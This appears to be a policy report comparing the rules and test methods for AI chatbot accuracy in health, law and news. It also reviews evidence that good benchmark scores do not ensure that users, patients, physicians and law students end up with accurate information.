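- **Law.** Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law are high-risk, with exceptions for narrow preparatory tasks. Research tools for law firms are not on the list.
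- **News.** Answering news questions is not on the list either. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or voting behavior, which would not normally include a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake.

Classification under the EU AI Act depends largely on the purpose the provider states. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because patients ask it about their symptoms, so the Act's accuracy requirement doesn't protect many of the people least able to notice an error. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These rules cover areas such as documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk, but they set no accuracy level for answers.

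The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers companies outside the EU if people use their AI system's output in the EU.

Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing device regulations, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry had lobbied for a single route through device law, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records its disappointment. As a partial concession, the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit duties such as those in Article 15 where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2, 2027, so the accuracy rules for a diagnostic chatbot could still change.

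### Test methods, mostly in draft

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to have these standards ready first.

One draft standard, ISO/IEC 23282, deals directly with accuracy in language systems. It is being developed as both an international and a European standard, and the public comment period ends on November 4, 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. According to the scope statement in DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, the standard will set requirements for applying each metric and give guidance on choosing metrics and interpreting the results. It therefore goes further than Article 15 by providing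 a test method.

The draft is very broad, though. The contents list from DIN (2026) is organized by language task and includes lip reading and handwriting recognition. Question answering gets about two of more than 110 pages, the requirements for test data get less than one page, and no chapter covers health, law or news. The draft includes human grading and error criteria, but many of its automatic metrics compare an output's wording with a reference text.

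ROUGE-1, one of the metrics listed for generated text, can give a high score to an answer with a dangerous error because it counts the words that two texts share. Suppose the reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" and the model writes "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin". All five of the model's words appear in the reference, so precision is 100%. Five of the reference's six words appear in the model's answer, so recall is 83%. The combined score is 91%. A company could therefore apply the metric correctly without learning whether its product is safe.

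The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI more generally. Part 2, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), adapts existing software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the risks. Part 8 is more relevant because it will cover systems that generate text from written prompts, but ISO still listed it as a working draft in mid-2026. Part 8 builds on 23282 and on Part 7, which covers deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Part 7 was also under development when SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) appeared in January.

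The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance for companies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version as of early December. In its comments, Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Reliability matters because chatbots can change their answers from day to day, as some did in Full Fact's test.

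A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and applies the distinction to 22 models and three benchmarks. The expected accuracy matters more to a buyer, but it is usually less certain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

Ten governments and institutions, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, have also agreed on some common advice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as their network's first guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers to define in advance what they are measuring and to check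 an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It also advises using the same rubric and grader for every model, though the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

This is sound advice, and many of the studies in health and law would be easier to interpret if their testers had followed it. But the guide does not explain how to build a test, how to interpret its results or how experts should assess professional work, and a hospital or law firm would need help with all three.

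### Health: reporting guidelines and device law

Two guidelines list what medical researchers should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, has 19 main items for studies that use language models in health care. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, followed later that year with 12 items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its items include the model's version, the prompts, the date of the queries and how the researchers defined a good answer.

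Those details can change how a reader interprets a result. The 2026 study by Tiller and colleagues, for example, describes chatbots as they were in February 2025. Neither guideline requires a company to test anything, and a chatbot can perform very badly in a study that follows every item.

Device regulators have more power, because they can keep a product off the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose or treat disease. Software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside those rules if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption.

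The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers test on data kept separate from the training data, report uncertainty and show results for different patient groups. The required accuracy depends on the device's intended use and risks, so no single maximum hallucination rate applies to every product.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also looks first at what the manufacturer intends a product to do. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that a low-risk device complies, but an independent body must check riskier ones. The MHRA has used a trial program, the AI Airlock, to work out what evidence manufacturers should provide for newer products. One of the first products in the program used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from NICE guidelines.

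### Law: the duty falls on the person who files

American courts have used an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, to punish lawyers for citing invented cases. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Some judges also require filers to state whether they used AI to help write the document.

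The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own professional rules. In a June 2025 ruling on two cases with false citations, the High Court in England said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check that research against authoritative sources.

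These rules are stricter than any accuracy threshold in one respect, because a single invented case can bring a penalty even if the other 99 citations are sound. But they apply only to people and documents, so the company that sold the research tool doesn't have to measure how often the tool is wrong, and lawyers can't learn its error rate from the penalties before buying it. It is reasonable for a lawyer to be the last person to check a filing, but much less reasonable to expect each law firm to discover separately that a product relies on overruled cases.

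### News: proposals without a binding test

The US government has moved away from this subject. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the national AI plan calls for removing references to misinformation from NIST's main framework for managing AI risks. An executive order of July 2025 did tell federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, but it sets no test or error limit and doesn't cover the models the public uses.

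In a campaign that began in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and other media organizations called on AI companies to use news only with permission and to make the original source visible and accessible. They also want the companies to work with publishers on standards for accuracy and transparency. These proposals would help readers check an answer, but they don't specify an acceptable error rate, and some of them also serve the publishers' commercial interests. Full Fact's five criteria, with its published questions and reference answers, are closer to a usable test, but companies aren't required to follow them.

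### The rules side by side

| Sector and use | Who must test or check | What they measure | Is there a threshold? | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, AI medical device in the EU | Manufacturer | Accuracy, by a metric it declares, from August 2028 | "Appropriate" level, no number | Independent conformity body |
| Health, AI medical device in the US | Manufacturer | Performance for the intended use | Depends on the product | FDA |
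| Health, general chatbot | Nobody | Nothing specified | No | Researchers, if they choose |
| Law, tool for judges in the EU | Provider | Accuracy, by a metric it declares, from December 2027 | "Appropriate" level, no number | Provider, under public supervision |
| Law, document filed in court | Lawyer or litigant | Whether the law supports the filing | No error rate, but one false citation can bring a penalty | Judge and opposing side |
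| News and voting, general chatbot | Nobody | Nothing specified | No | Broadcasters and fact-checkers, if they choose |

### One standard or several?

The best argument for a common standard is that buyers can't compare products when testers use different totals and allow different tools. Much of a good test is also the same in every sector. Tests in medicine and law, for example, can use the same formula to correct a grader's errors, and both need to ask a question more than once.

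A common standard would also save effort, because many specialist products rely on the same few models and small organizations can't design their own tests. The EU has accepted a version of this argument, and its amending law requires the Commission to request standards that let a company satisfy the AI Act and existing product-safety law together.

NIST's latest draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organizations a four-stage process for building their own assessments, on the view that requirements and test methods vary a great deal between applications. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A test of medical answers has to detect a missing warning, while a test of legal answers has to account for which court's decisions bind the user, so any single set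 of questions would do at least one of these jobs badly.

A common test could also end up measuring whatever is easiest to mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push testers towards measuring what a machine can score. In law, that could mean checking whether a cited case exists but not whether it supports the point, and companies would then improve what was checked.

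The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly want to standardize different things. A common standard for reporting test results would be useful and fairly easy to write, but a common set of questions or pass mark would do harm, since a 2% error rate might be tolerable for background questions about the news and unacceptable for drug doses.

The common part could require every tester to publish:

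- the definition of an error, and the total behind each rate
- the counts of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers, with omissions listed separately
- the product version, settings, tools and dates
- the source and date of the reference answers
- the number of separate questions and conversations, and the margin of error
- the automatic grader's sensitivity and specificity on a hand-graded sample from the same subject.

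Experts in each sector would choose the questions, write the reference answers and decide how serious each kind of error is. A regulator could set a pass mark for a particular use, for example by limiting severe errors in advice about drug interactions.

A vendor could still fill in such a form honestly after testing its product on easy questions, so someone other than the vendor has to choose the questions and keep some of them secret. Governments can do this. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, although the program begins with image analysis.

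In health, device regulators could take on this role under their existing powers. Law has no equivalent regulator for research tools, but courts and large firms could refuse to buy products that have no published independent test. News is the hardest case, because a government that decides which answers about politics are correct could easily abuse that power. An official test could reasonably cover polling dates and registration deadlines, which election offices already publish. For everything else, it would be safer to leave the reference answers to several independent organizations that publish their evidence.

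## Do good test scores mean that users end up with accurate information?

Good test scores don't guarantee that users end up with accurate information. Most tests measure what a model writes, but people can still be misinformed if they leave out a symptom, misread the reply or trust a citation they never open. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Doctors and law students seem to benefit more from AI, but they also miss some of its errors.

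### What a benchmark score stands for

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam, for example, may show whether someone knows the rules of the road, but it is poor evidence that they can park. Similarly, a high score on medical exam questions may be good evidence of medical knowledge but weak evidence that a patient will get good advice.

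In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The table shows some of their main counts.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
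| Took at least some questions from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues recommend defining the concept, sampling questions that represent it, analyzing the errors and explaining why the score should matter in practice.

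The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Even so, the low share of real-world tasks is a good reason not to use benchmark scores to predict what users will experience.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Tests of the same ability should rank models more similarly than tests of different abilities do. But knowledge tests often agreed with reasoning tests as closely as with other knowledge tests. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. A buyer who chooses a model for its high knowledge score may therefore be choosing the model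 with the greatest general ability, which is useful but different from knowledge.

### A medical trial with the public

Comparing benchmarks with each other can't show what happens when people use a model, and few health studies observe this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found that most work on health information either graded chatbot replies or asked people about their own use of chatbots.

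Bean also led the trial with 1,298 people, in which some participants judged medical scenarios with help from GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and a control group worked without AI. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that participants who used a model did no better than the control group. A benchmark could not have shown this, because it has no control group.

Internet searches may have the same problem as chatbots. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which searching online led only a small fraction of people to change their minds about a diagnosis or how urgently to seek care.

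Information can get lost at two points: the user has to tell the model enough, and then has to take the right answer from its reply. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, that users supply enough facts 60% of the time, and that they accept a right answer 60% of the time. If nobody finds the answer in another way, the share of users who end up with it is

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34%.

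These figures are invented, but they show why a better model might not help much. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would increase the result only to 36%, while raising both of the other figures to 80% instead would increase it to 61%.

### Is it the user's fault?

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in Bean's trial largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. That is probably part of the explanation, but a good doctor asks for what the patient leaves out. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations with simulated patients, and the 15 models tested were much less accurate than they were with the written records. Resident physicians who interviewed simulated patients were nearly twice as accurate as the models and needed fewer turns. The models often stopped asking questions too early, which accounts for at least some of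 their lost accuracy.

No one seems to have repeated Bean's trial with newer models yet, but a small test from the summer of 2026 suggests that the problem remains. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more alarming later. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening.

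Hua and colleagues gave the cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medication. A patient who felt too ill to read a long reply might have stopped there.

A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice eliminated the early home-care advice in all 12 conversations. It improved the questions themselves less, since only one model then asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The test covered only four cases, with one run for each combination of case, model and instruction, and the developer interface may not behave like the companies' apps. The test is better evidence that it matters whether a model asks questions before giving advice than of how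 often patients come to harm.

Breda and colleagues at Google report the most encouraging result. They randomly assigned 13,917 people using the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer products do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician.

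The chatbots that interviewed users were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Two of them asked standard questions from medical training and were right in 77.5% of cases. The other two chose their own questions and were right in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

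This suggests that developers can recover some of the lost information by making the model ask for it. The finding doesn't contradict Bean's trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list but didn't score what participants believed or did afterwards. A person can receive a list with the right diagnosis in fourth place and act on the first diagnosis instead.

### Doctors can also follow a wrong answer

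Medical training helps only partly with this last step. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions, each once before and once after seeing a model's answer with passages from its sources. The invitation did not mention that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but some also made errors by following the model.

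In the trial that accompanied NOHARM, physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. An ideal user would accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, but testing the model alone can't show how well people do this.

### Law students with and without AI

The best evidence from law comes from a randomized trial of finished work, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Law students completed six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. Each student did two with OpenAI's o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources, while o1-preview reasons before answering but had no legal database. The graders didn't know which tool a student had used. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students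 took part.

The table gives results from the 2025 preprint, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality, on four of six assignments | about 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

The improvement in quality came mostly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on an assignment about a single document that the students had in front of them. This is slightly worrying because a supervising lawyer may well trust a clear memo more than a muddled one, even if the clear one is no more accurate.

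Students with Vincent AI left about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, according to the preprint's abstract. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the counts are small, with 11 hallucinations for o1-preview and 3 for Vincent AI. If every student finished, each tool was used for about 254 assignments, so at most 4.3% of those done with o1-preview and 1.2% of those done with Vincent AI contained a hallucination. If hallucinations were independent and equally likely with either tool, 14 of them would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

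These rates are far below the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial legal products. The two sets of rates aren't comparable, because Magesh's team graded the tools' replies to difficult questions, while Schwarcz and colleagues graded work that students handed in after they had a chance to remove errors. A law firm needs to know the error rates both before and after its lawyers check the output. Measuring both on the same assignments would show how much checking reduces errors.

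Both tools date from 2024. Students may also check more or less carefully than practicing lawyers. Two law firms and the two universities funded the trial, and the vendors provided free access but no money.

### Do people open the cited sources?

Checking an AI answer depends on opening its sources, which people seldom do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) observed a panel of Google users and found that when an AI Overview appeared above the search results, only 1% of visits led to a click on a source it cited. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. Sources were usually available, since Pew Research Center found that 88% of the AI summaries it collected in March 2025 cited at least three.

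Chatbot users may check references slightly more often. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of clicking on references (about 12%) and hovering over them (about 22%). Participants were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate.

People report much more checking when asked about it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who see AI search answers said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a 2026 British survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would open at least one link to a media site, compared with 34% for a Google search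 with an AI Overview.

The 34% is a share of people, while the 1% is a share of visits. Someone who opens a source once in 50 searches could honestly answer yes to the survey. But the observed 1% is much more useful for estimating how many errors readers catch. If 1,000 people see a faulty overview and behave like the panel, about ten will open a source it cites.

Users sometimes have no source to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite sources for longer, more complex and riskier questions, so users were less able to check the answers where a mistake could do more harm.

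### What errors do to trust in the publisher

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, commissioned the British survey from Ipsos, which questioned 1,000 people for the AOP's *Artificial Intelligence Publisher Impact Study*. Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism, ran the results as a series of comment articles. The last, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), reports that over 90% of people trusted an AI answer that cited a source they trusted completely, compared with about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10% for one they completely distrusted.

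The AOP wants AI companies to give publishers a better deal, so it benefits from showing that publishers' names are valuable. The figures also describe a correlation, which may arise because people who trust the news in general trust AI answers more, whichever source the answers cite.

According to AOP's summary (2026), people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust the source. A citation may therefore discourage people from checking an answer, even though it is meant to help them do so. This is a good reason for testers to take misattribution seriously, especially as 31% of replies in the EBU and BBC study had significant sourcing problems.

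Publishers can also be blamed for errors they didn't make. Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a study for the BBC, found that 35% of people held the news source responsible for mistakes in an AI summary, and that such mistakes reduced trust in the outlet the summary named. None of these studies measured whether readers came to believe something false. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people accurate or faulty answers and ask them about the facts a few days later.

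### The case for testing models alone

Model-only tests are still useful because researchers can run them on the day a company releases a model and can easily repeat them with exactly the same questions. A trial with people takes so long that the models it tests may be obsolete by publication, as GPT-4o was.

Model-only tests can also isolate a single cause. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 medical scenarios and changed one detail at a time, such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Hua and colleagues report that the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high when a relative played down the symptoms, although the plausible range was wide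 (3.7 to 36.6). The change was usually towards less urgent care. In ordinary use, patients whose relatives play down their symptoms might differ from other patients in many ways, so researchers would struggle to tell whether the relatives' comments changed the recommendation.

The format of the questions can still distort the results of a controlled test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this objection to the ChatGPT Health study. A tester can deal with this problem by asking the same questions in several formats, which is again much easier without human participants.

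Low scores on model-only tests are more informative than high ones. A model that gets a drug dose wrong when the question is clear is unlikely to do better when a patient describes the problem badly, so a low score is usually enough to reject the model. A high score shows only that the model can give the right answer under favorable conditions, and newer models don't always improve even under those conditions. Marvin Kopka, who tested how well models judge whether patients need medical care, says in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* that better exam results don't necessarily make a model more useful in practice.

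Simulated users are a compromise between testing a model alone and testing it with people. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer exam questions. The models' accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were with their help. Training a simulated user on some of the conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real people by more than 20 points on new questions. However, this method still needs real conversations for training, and a frightened patient probably writes differently from a volunteer answering exam questions.

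Each kind of evidence suits different decisions.

| Evidence | Decisions it can support | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model alone | Rejecting weak models, or delaying an update that makes answers worse | Whether users will ask the right questions and understand the replies |
| Test with simulated users | Changing how a chatbot interviews people | Whether real users will respond in the same way |
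| Randomized trial with the intended users | Introducing a product in place of what people use now | Whether the result holds for a later model or different users |
| Records of real use | Deciding whether citations or warnings are an adequate safeguard | Whether people who ignored them were misled |

A hospital considering a symptom chatbot could use benchmarks to narrow ten models down to two, then use simulated patients to improve how those two models ask questions. It could then randomly assign real patients to the better chatbot or to its existing telephone line, and measure how many chose the right level of care. After each update, it could send the chatbot the patients' opening messages from the trial again, and repeat the trial only if the replies had changed substantially.
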